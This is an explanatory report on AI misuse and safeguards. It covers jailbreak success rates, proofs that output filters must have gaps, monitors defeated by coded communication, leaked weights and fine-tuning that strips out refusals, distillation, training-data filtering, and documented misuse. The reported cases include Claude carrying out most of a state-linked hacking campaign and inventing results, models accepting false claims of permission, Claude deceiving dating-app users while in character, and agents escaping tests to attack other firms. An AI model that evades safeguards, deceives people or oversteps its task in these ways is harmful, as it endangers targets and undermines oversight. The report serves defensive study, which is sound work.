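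If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs an average of 1/p attempts to succeed once, so a classifier that cuts p to a tenth raises that average tenfold. In Anthropic's tests, the 2025 design had one high-risk vulnerability for every 53,000 attempts and the final system had one for every 198,000. At those rates, an attacker would need about 37,000 attempts for a 50% chance of success against the 2025 design and about 137,000 against the final system.

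Dropping the assumption of independence can change the answer greatly. If 1 percent of techniques work a tenth of the time and the rest never work, a randomly chosen technique has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working on any given attempt. An attacker who tries 3,000 different techniques once each has a 95 percent chance of at least one success, but an attacker who picks one technique at random and repeats it 3,000 times has only a 1 percent chance, because 99 percent of techniques never work.

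Attackers can also learn from which requests the model refuses and adjust the next one, so p rises as they go. Once they find a technique that works, later attempts with it may succeed nearly every time until the company notices. The company can limit n by closing accounts that keep triggering the classifiers.

A single success may also be of little use to an attacker. Making a weapon takes many steps, and the attacker needs usable answers about most of them. If a technique had a 50% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it would have a 1 in 256 chance of getting answers to all eight of Anthropic's test questions on the first try. This is why testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks. The assumption of independence is doubtful here too, since a method that gets one question past the filter often works for related ones.

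The same formula applies to a test that finds nothing. If 3 in 1,000 of FAR.AI's combinations had been universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, a random sample of 1,000 would still have contained none about 5 percent of the time. The random search therefore cannot rule out a rate just below 3 in 1,000, which could mean nearly 300,000 universal jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million combinations.

### Proofs that no filter is perfect

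Before NIST's Apostol Vassilev proved that safeguards have limits, three papers had reached similar conclusions in different ways. Each paper's argument depends on assumptions that a developer can partly avoid.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a filter that has to judge what an output means or does, not just how it looks. If the output is a computer program, Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. A filter therefore can't correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless. It could avoid passing any harmful ones by blocking every program it failed to analyse, but then it would block many harmless programs too. The theorem assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory. For real programs, an answer may exist but take too much computation to find.

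Their other argument does not rely on the theory of computation. If an attacker can split a harmful task into steps that are each acceptable and combine the answers afterwards, a filter that judges each exchange separately and allows every step must let the whole task through. The company could forbid the harmless steps or try to recognise the pattern across many conversations. But the attacker has to know which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, and a novice often does not know this.

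Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, look at the model without any filter. They treat a trained model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, where training has made the bad part's share, α, very small but not zero. They also assume that a prompt can contain sentences that fit the bad part better than the good one. Each such sentence shifts the model towards bad behaviour. If each is k times as likely under the bad part, then after n sentences the odds of bad behaviour are

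α/(1 − α) × kⁿ.

Suppose the initial probability of bad behaviour, α, is one in a million, and each sentence of the attacker's prompt doubles the odds of it. After 20 sentences, good and bad behaviour are about equally likely. If further training reduces α to one in a billion, the attacker needs only ten more sentences. Under these assumptions, training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it always leaves a prompt that brings it back, and the required prompt lengthens only slowly as the behaviour gets rarer. But the attacker still has to find the right sentences, and a separate classifier may recognise them.

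*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines the limits of the classifiers themselves. It assumes that the filter has much less computing power than the model it guards, and that certain standard problems in cryptography are hard. Under these assumptions, it proves that models can exist for which no such filter can distinguish some harmful prompts from harmless ones. Understanding those prompts takes more computation than the filter can perform, but not more than the model can. The paper also proves a related result for filters on the output.

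AISI has described a practical version of this problem. If an attacker and a capable model communicate in a language that a weaker monitor can't interpret, the monitor is of little use. The proof applies less strongly to Anthropic's probes, even though they are tiny, because they use activations the model computes while interpreting the request. A company could also use a filter as powerful as the model, but that would roughly double its computing costs.

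Like Vassilev's proof, these results don't establish how much effort a jailbreak takes. Wolf and colleagues calculate the length of a jailbreak prompt, but not the time needed to find one. Despite the limits on filters, the effort needed to break the models in FAR.AI's test varied more than a hundredfold. A regulator could therefore set a minimum, in hours of expert work or number of attempts, and expect companies to meet it. It would have to keep repeating the tests, because new attack tools can make an unchanged model easier to break.

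### Verifying an answer before releasing it

Goertzel agrees that no system can be perfectly resistant, but thinks developers could get closer by relying less on one neural network to judge another. In his proposal, a model's risky outputs are quarantined. Several independent tools then translate each output into a formal description of what it does, what resources it uses and what the tools could not determine. If the output is a program, they can also run it in an isolated environment. A logic-based system combines the results with evidence about the user, such as proof that they own the code, and decides what to release.

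Any one tool can flag an output, but none can approve it merely because it finds no problem. The system treats whatever it cannot analyse as risky. It can also release part of an answer. In a case like Amazon's, it might provide a patch and a test that the patch works, but withhold the steps for an attack. This is more flexible than a refusal, but Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit by studying a patch.

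Goertzel concedes that the method would not always capture an output's real purpose. Formal verification can prove precisely stated facts about a program, such as that it never sends data over a network. It is much harder to state in logic that a page of text would help a poisoner. The translation into formal terms is another weak point, because language models would do much of it and an attacker could try to mislead them. Goertzel would check their work by translating the formal description back and comparing it with the original, and by running programs to see what they do.

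He also expects independent experts to build better verifiers for their own fields than any single company could, and argues that verifiers from different teams would fail in different ways. That is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how far these tools' mistakes overlap, as Anthropic did for its classifiers. He considers the approach better suited to software than to biology, because people can patch a program after an attack but cannot recall a released pathogen.

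His essay proposes an architecture but reports no tests of it. To show that it improves on classifiers, he would need to subject it to the same kind of red-teaming, with thousands of hours of adaptive attacks, and publish how many harmless requests it blocked. Blocking everything the system cannot analyse could make that number very high. Anthropic's final system, which covers a much narrower range of topics, refuses one request in 2,000.

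## Leaked and released model weights: copies that cannot be recalled

Classifiers, monitoring and account bans run on a developer's servers, so they protect a model only while the developer holds every copy. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. A week later, someone posted a link to the complete files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and Meta lost control of who had copies. Futurism reported that the leaker was most likely someone Meta had given early access.

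The link led to a torrent, a form of file sharing in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on to others. Each download makes the file easier to get, and there is no central server to shut down. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) reproduced a post from a user who, by 4 March, had the smallest LLaMA model running on a private machine with about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. According to CyberScoop, someone asked Meta to add the torrent link to its GitHub page.

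Users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where programmers share software and AI models, and *Runaway LLaMA* notes that Meta responded with takedown requests. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) complained about one GitHub project and other users' copies of it, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in that network. This made the weights harder to find on well-known sites, but it could not affect the torrent or the copies people had finished downloading two weeks earlier.

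In mid-March researchers at Stanford University turned the smallest version of LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. They used the model under Meta's research licence, but the leak allowed anyone else to repeat the work. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The leak probably did little direct harm, because LLaMA was only somewhat better than GPT-3, a model from 2020.

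The French company Mistral had a similar leak around 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model on Hugging Face that behaved much like Mistral's. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. The files were still online when VentureBeat reported the story. According to Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* (2024), Mensch did not demand their removal but suggested that the poster "might consider attribution". The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company identify whose copy leaked but cannot help recall it.

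Both leaks came from people with permission to use the weights, and both became known because the leakers published the weights. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a theft or leak of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026. When *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic models "escaping" that summer, it means that AI agents broke out of tests and attacked other companies' systems, not that somebody copied the weights.

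A thief who wanted to use a model, or sell it quietly, would have no reason to announce the theft, and the original would still work as before. The company might notice an unusual data transfer or login, and outsiders might later notice a rival model that gave suspiciously similar answers. If the thief ran the copy privately, there might be no outward sign. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model.

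### What the developer gives up

Anthropic could respond to the reported jailbreak of Fable 5 by adding a new classifier. A developer cannot do this for a copy of a model on somebody else's computer, where it cannot see the requests or ban the user. Nobody could list all the machines that hold LLaMA, whereas the known stocks of smallpox virus are held in two inspected laboratories.

The holder of a copy can also change it. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it (training it further on a fairly small set of examples), and more fine-tuning can undo this. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Later researchers designed safeguards to resist retraining, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo them within several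 hundred training steps (small adjustments of the weights). Some safeguards also wear off when a user fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose.

In *Illusory Safety* (2025), FAR.AI found the same weakness in the strongest hosted models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune. Those companies could still inspect the training data or withdraw the service, which someone who publishes weights cannot do.

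Many users of open-weight models don't need to retrain them to get past their safeguards. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with requests about terrorism, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every direct request, but three jailbreaks that required little skill succeeded between 98 and 100 percent of the time in every field.

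The easiest of the three jailbreaks took an attacker about 15 minutes. Somebody had shared it on social media for the previous DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged on the new one. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes to develop. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas the jailbreaks that Anthropic's researchers tested on Claude Opus 4 made its answers to science questions much less accurate.

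Struppek and his colleagues used DeepSeek's own hosted service, so their result concerns jailbreaks, not the removal of safeguards from a copy. DeepSeek could block all three techniques on that service, but not in copies people have already downloaded. A hosted model can be just as easy to jailbreak, as FAR.AI found when it jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but its owner can fix it for every user at once.

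### Protecting weights from thieves

Theft and deliberate release both put copies of a model's weights outside the developer's control. Better security can prevent theft, but a company that publishes its weights has chosen to give up control, usually legally.

The standard reference on weight theft is a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a company that holds valuable weights. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company, Irregular, the researchers estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each attack. They then defined five security levels (SL), each based on the strongest attacker it should stop.

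| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

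The attacker's budget is a million times larger at the last level than at the first. A company at SL3 should be safe from nearly all criminals, but a determined intelligence service could probably still steal its model weights.

The security level any company has reached is hard to determine. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gave only a personal estimate because current levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". Published safety policies give targets instead. In 2025 Google DeepMind recommended protection at about SL2 for models that could substantially help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's stricter security standard of that year was not designed to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Either company may have improved its defences since.

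SL5 still looks some way off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for the level, appeared only in May 2026. In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Nevo has proposed a national programme to reach SL5.

Model weights are large, which helps defenders. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Someone could copy that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the company limits outgoing data to one megabit per second, the same transfer takes 93 days, which gives the company much more time to notice it.

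No such limit protects the knowledge of how to build the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a training method can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, and lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A thief with these secrets would still have to pay for training but could avoid many expensive mistakes.

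### Learning from a rival's answers

A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Stanford team built Alpaca this way, using 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The dispute is over companies that distil a rival's model in violation of its terms of use.

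Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale, and Google described similar attempts against Gemini. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning. According to MeriTalk, they named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

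The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim. According to TechRadar, the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously. The amounts of data suggest that distillation supplements ordinary training and cannot replace it. Even five billion tokens would be less than 1 percent of the 550 billion that O'Brien and colleagues used to train a small research model. But a leading model's answers may be far more useful per token than ordinary web text, especially for teaching a model to reason or write code.

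A distilled model is usually an imperfect copy. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that foreign companies could not reproduce the full abilities of American models through distillation. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he was more worried that they could leave out the original's security measures. A new model learns to refuse harmful requests only if its developer trains it to, and it has none of the original's classifiers. Several of the accused companies also publish their weights, so an ability copied from a closed American model can end up in files that anyone can download.

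Defences on hosted models offer some protection here. If a classifier blocks answers about nerve agents, nobody can collect those answers to train on. It cannot block programming answers in the same way because customers pay for them, even though programming skill also makes a model better at hacking. Companies can still look for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such direct campaigns fairly simple to stop but sees no easy way to prevent companies from buying other people's conversations with a model. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the US government's plans will worry Chinese laboratories much.

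New weaknesses also keep appearing. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) described a flaw in OpenAI's service that let researchers move reasoning records from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper.

### How long withholding an ability lasts

When a company keeps a dangerous ability behind safeguards, open-weight models eventually catch up. AISI calls the interval "preparation time" for defenders.

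The research group Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general ability. For each day in a period, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months for January to May 2026, or six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one.

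AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from February on the short tasks. On the network attacks, it got about as far as a closed model from the previous November. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) give more recent estimates. An independent analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, separates tests whose questions are public from tests that developers cannot see in advance.

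| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) and 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

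The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Epoch AI also notes that leading companies do not always release their best models, so the comparison may leave out the most capable ones. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

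It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's new range is lower than the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025, but Barry's later estimate is at the upper end of the new range. AISI also cautions that open-weight developers may take longer to match the unusually large advances that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Attackers also have to be able to afford the model. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. If using an ability costs C dollars when the first open-weight model acquires it, and an attacker can spend B dollars, the attacker has to wait another

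12 × ln(C/B) / ln 13 months.

By this estimate, the cost of using an ability would fall tenfold, from $10,000 to an attacker's budget of $1,000, in about 11 months. With a further lag of 4 to 7 months, withholding the ability would keep it from that attacker for 15 to 18 months. The estimate depends heavily on how fast costs fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites studies in which the annual fall ranged from about threefold on one mathematics test to a thousandfold for some levels of performance. If costs fell 3.2-fold a year, the same tenfold drop would take about two years.

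The second wait disappears if the attacker can already afford the ability, as was usually the case in AISI's tests. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. On tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could both always solve, DeepSeek cost 28 cents per task and Claude cost $12.50. For hacking, then, withholding an ability probably gives defenders little more time than the lag.

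Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies in April 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put the first comparable open-weight model between August and November. No test has yet established that one exists, but open-weight models had become capable attackers by then. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders who had spent the summer finding and fixing flaws were better off, but they also needed to deliver each fix faster.

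The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, which gives authorities one remaining point of control. NTIA, a US government agency that studied open models, observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal takedown requests may work. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer trailed the frontier by a year or less, so this control is temporary.

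### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Before release, a developer can prevent a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology. Earlier safeguards mostly trained models to suppress dangerous knowledge, so an attacker only had to undo the suppression. If the model lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to supply the material and teach the model from scratch.

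The researchers filtered the training text in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms that often appear in papers on dangerous biology, and more than 90 percent of documents passed because they contained fewer than two of them. A small language model then checked whether the rest were really about dangerous biology. Because the model processed so few documents, the filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document the first had flagged.

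They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They tested the models with a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless by itself. Many of the questions were poor tests of knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, when guessing should score 25. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version in which the model could not compare the choices. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of other subjects.

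The filtered models also withstood retraining. After the researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, they still had much less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered model. The researchers estimated that this was more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly weakened the other safeguards they tested.

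Each 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. That would not deter anyone seriously trying to build a weapon, although a larger model would cost more to retrain and an attacker would also need to collect suitable text. The experiment does not show how much retraining it would take to overcome the model's resistance.

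Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers gave a filtered model a relevant scientific abstract, it answered questions about the abstract well. Adding a second safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics reduced this ability. But every combination of safeguards failed when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the information. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right documents could also read them directly, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring if the model can explain a difficult paper to a novice or correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure.

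They also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones by adding documents that described dangerous biology incorrectly. This gave no clear benefit and often improved the models' scores on the questions they were supposed to fail.

Filtering training data suits subjects that few people need and that a filter can separate from the rest of science. It suits hacking much less, because hacking depends mostly on general programming ability, and a model trained without any text about code would lose most of its commercial value. Filtering also can't help with models that are already public. Every developer whose models are capable enough to pose a serious risk has to filter the data for every later release, including developers that currently do very little to protect their models.

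### The case for open weights

Open-weight models are also dependable, because no company or government can withdraw a copy that someone has downloaded. Foreign customers of Fable 5 lost access within hours when the US government intervened in June 2026, whereas users of a downloaded model would have kept it. A hospital or bank can also run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending confidential data to an AI company, and a developer can adapt one to an unusual task.

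Open weights also help safety research. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models so that others could attack them, and AISI uses open weights for some of its research on how models work. Defenders can use open-weight models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can be reused against millions of others.

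Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers this overstated. A ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, much faster than a hospital can change its defences. Even some supporters of open models have become less certain. After a series of severe software flaws came to light in October 2026, Lambert reconsidered his earlier view of the danger in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He still took the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working.

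Most of the benefits of open weights do not require a model to be at the frontier of hacking or biology. A hospital can summarise patient records with a model that cannot plan an attack on a power grid. This favours testing each model for dangerous abilities before release and publishing its weights if the results are acceptable. Because published weights cannot be recalled, these tests are the last chance to prevent a mistake that could be corrected later with a hosted model. The White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models nevertheless reportedly leaves out open-weight models.

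## Recorded misuse: which cases are seen and which are not

Classifiers, account bans and withheld weights should all reduce misuse, but nobody knows how much misuse there is. Disease counts can also miss most cases. In 1967 governments reported only about one smallpox case in a hundred, and polio usually spreads without symptoms. When epidemiologists see a case count, they ask how many cases it misses, how late the counted cases were discovered, and who noticed them. For AI misuse, the answers vary greatly, even among the best-documented cases.

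### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

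Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the practical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. The operators had told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude also hindered them by inventing results, such as passwords that did not work, so they had to check its output.

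The campaign went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's monitoring. Over the next ten days, the company worked out the campaign's full extent, banned accounts as it found them and warned affected organisations. It told the public in November but did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it ran unnoticed. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude, not any work it may have done with another company's model.

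Even a short delay in detecting misuse can be too long. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes thieves linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters who took an enterprise software company's data within hours of getting in. They also stole access keys for AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider may at first have mistaken this activity for the rightful owner's.

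### Logs that attackers left behind

Researchers at Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied misuse from the attackers' side. AI programming tools often save users' prompts on their own computers. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), some hackers had accidentally exposed these records online. The records came from users of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Cursor.

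Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports finding no sophisticated jailbreaks. Most of the attackers simply claimed to have permission, and the models usually accepted the claim. One attacker used a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model started objecting only after it had delivered the basic tool, and by then the attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. In another log, a model called a bulk emailer's plan "phishing-adjacent", then withdrew the objection when the sender claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were users of the sender's own site.

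Some refusals held. Models declined to test companies' systems without proof of authorisation, and refused a request to build a fake personnel form for stealing passwords. But one attacker who was refused switched to a model without safeguards, which completed the task. Attackers' skill mattered more than the safeguards. Novices ended up with crude tools they could not improve, while experts built effective systems for breaking into networks.

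These logs cannot show how often safeguards stop an attacker. Talos could study only people careless enough to leave their records exposed, and some turned out to be legitimate security researchers. But the logs are good evidence that a false claim of permission often works, and on more than one company's model. Providers may also know little about such misuse, since an outside group found these cases, and did so by relying on the attackers' mistakes.

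### Three million images in eleven days

In late December 2025, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated around three million sexualised images, about 23,000 of which appeared to depict children (Gilmour, 2026, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*). *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (Briefly, 2026) gives the period as 29 December to 8 January.

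Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* explains that CCDH based these totals on a sample of 20,000 of 4.6 million posts, and judged 65 percent of the sampled images to be sexualised and 0.5 percent to depict children. Applying those shares to all the posts gives 3 million and 23,000. The second figure depends on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. CCDH did not check whether the people shown had consented, so the larger total includes some images that harmed nobody.

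Restrictions came within about two weeks. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, and Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. By 15 January X had announced that it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) cites reports that users in the UK, France and Belgium could still make such images that morning. The changes reportedly covered Grok's public replies on X but not its separate assistant, whose output outsiders could not see.

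Researchers could measure this harm because so much of it was public. A second group, AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok over eight days without needing the company's records. Computer Weekly (2026) reports that 53 percent of the images AI Forensics studied showed people in "minimal attire". If the people who made these images had used a model on their own computers and kept the results private, neither group could have counted them.

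### Misuse that needs no jailbreak

Altering photographs of people was a Grok feature, and users only had to ask. Elon Musk, who controls X, suggested that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes make Grok do something unexpected, but that cannot account for most of the three million images. Stronger jailbreak defences would have changed little until X changed what it permitted.

Fraud can also consist entirely of permitted conversations. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese company was using Claude to run more than 4,700 invented characters on a network of over 20 dating apps. In two weeks the characters talked to at least 25,000 people, and the company had told these people that every profile was human. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so the deception was apparent only to someone who knew how the apps were advertised. In a few conversations, a customer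 disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, and Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

A false claim of permission is harder to classify. It is a jailbreak by the usual definition, but developers cannot patch it as they would a technical trick, because honest security testers make the same claim. A classifier trained to block it would mostly block those testers. A company needs information from outside the conversation, such as proof of identity, to tell testers from attackers.

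Attackers also split harmful projects into parts that look harmless. Glukhov and colleagues showed in theory that a filter judging each exchange separately cannot stop this, and Anthropic has since seen it in practice. A group in northern Yemen spread its work on guidance software for rockets and missiles over many sessions. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed.

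In other cases the harm depends only on who is asking. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and write requests for quotes. The goods had civilian and military uses, and included magnetic sensors and oxygen equipment for aircrew. Anthropic thinks the customers were probably Russian government bodies and defence companies. The same requests would have been unremarkable from a European hospital or airline.

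### What the counts leave out

AI companies publish several kinds of numbers about misuse. In January and July, Anthropic (2026) reported how many accounts it had banned in the previous six months, so the two totals can be compared. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses a selection of banned hackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts networks of accounts that broke the company's rules.

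| Published figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4 million accounts | January to June 2026 | All Anthropic's bans, whatever the violation |
| 1.45 million accounts | July to December 2025 | The same |
| 832 accounts | March 2025 to March 2026 | Accounts Anthropic banned for hacking and knew enough about to analyse |
| More than 40 networks | February 2024 to October 2025 | Groups that OpenAI disrupted and chose to report |

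Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold in six months, but this doesn't show that misuse rose. The total includes people whose only violation was using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. The company may also have gained users or become better at finding violations. Better detection raised reported smallpox cases in western Africa in 1968, when teams started searching harder. Mistaken bans may have become more common too, since Anthropic reversed about 11 percent of appealed bans in the first half of 2026, up from about 3 percent in the previous six months.

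The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people involved. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used 5,380 fraudulent accounts in a single scheme to pass its own customers' requests to Claude. In another investigation, Anthropic found one account that a reseller was sharing among more than a dozen unrelated customers.

In Anthropic's sample of 832 hackers, the share it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, as the company believes, but the rise could also reflect a change in what its investigators pursued, because Anthropic chose the accounts it had most detail about.

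None of these figures has a denominator. To calculate how common misuse is, a company would need to know how many people use its models and how many of them it fails to catch. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate hidden cases by comparing two independent lists. If one list contains a cases, the other contains b, and m cases appear on both, the total is roughly

a × b / m.

Suppose a company has banned 400 attackers, and outside researchers recover logs from 50 attackers, 10 of whom the company had already banned. If the company has caught the same share of all attackers, one fifth, the total is about 2,000. AI companies could make this kind of estimate by comparing their bans with logs like those Talos recovered. The estimate would be too low if careless attackers were more likely both to be banned and to have their logs recovered.

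Threat reports are also meant to warn other companies about new methods. Anthropic writes that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published that October, covers just two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, cases reach the company through its own detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. These reports show what attackers can do, but not how many attackers there are.

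Attackers' capabilities have changed quickly. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and gained no "novel offensive capability" from its models. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Google's threat researchers identified a criminal using an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and believed that AI had helped to develop it. Google uses what it learns from misuse to improve its classifiers, so even an unrepresentative set of cases is useful.

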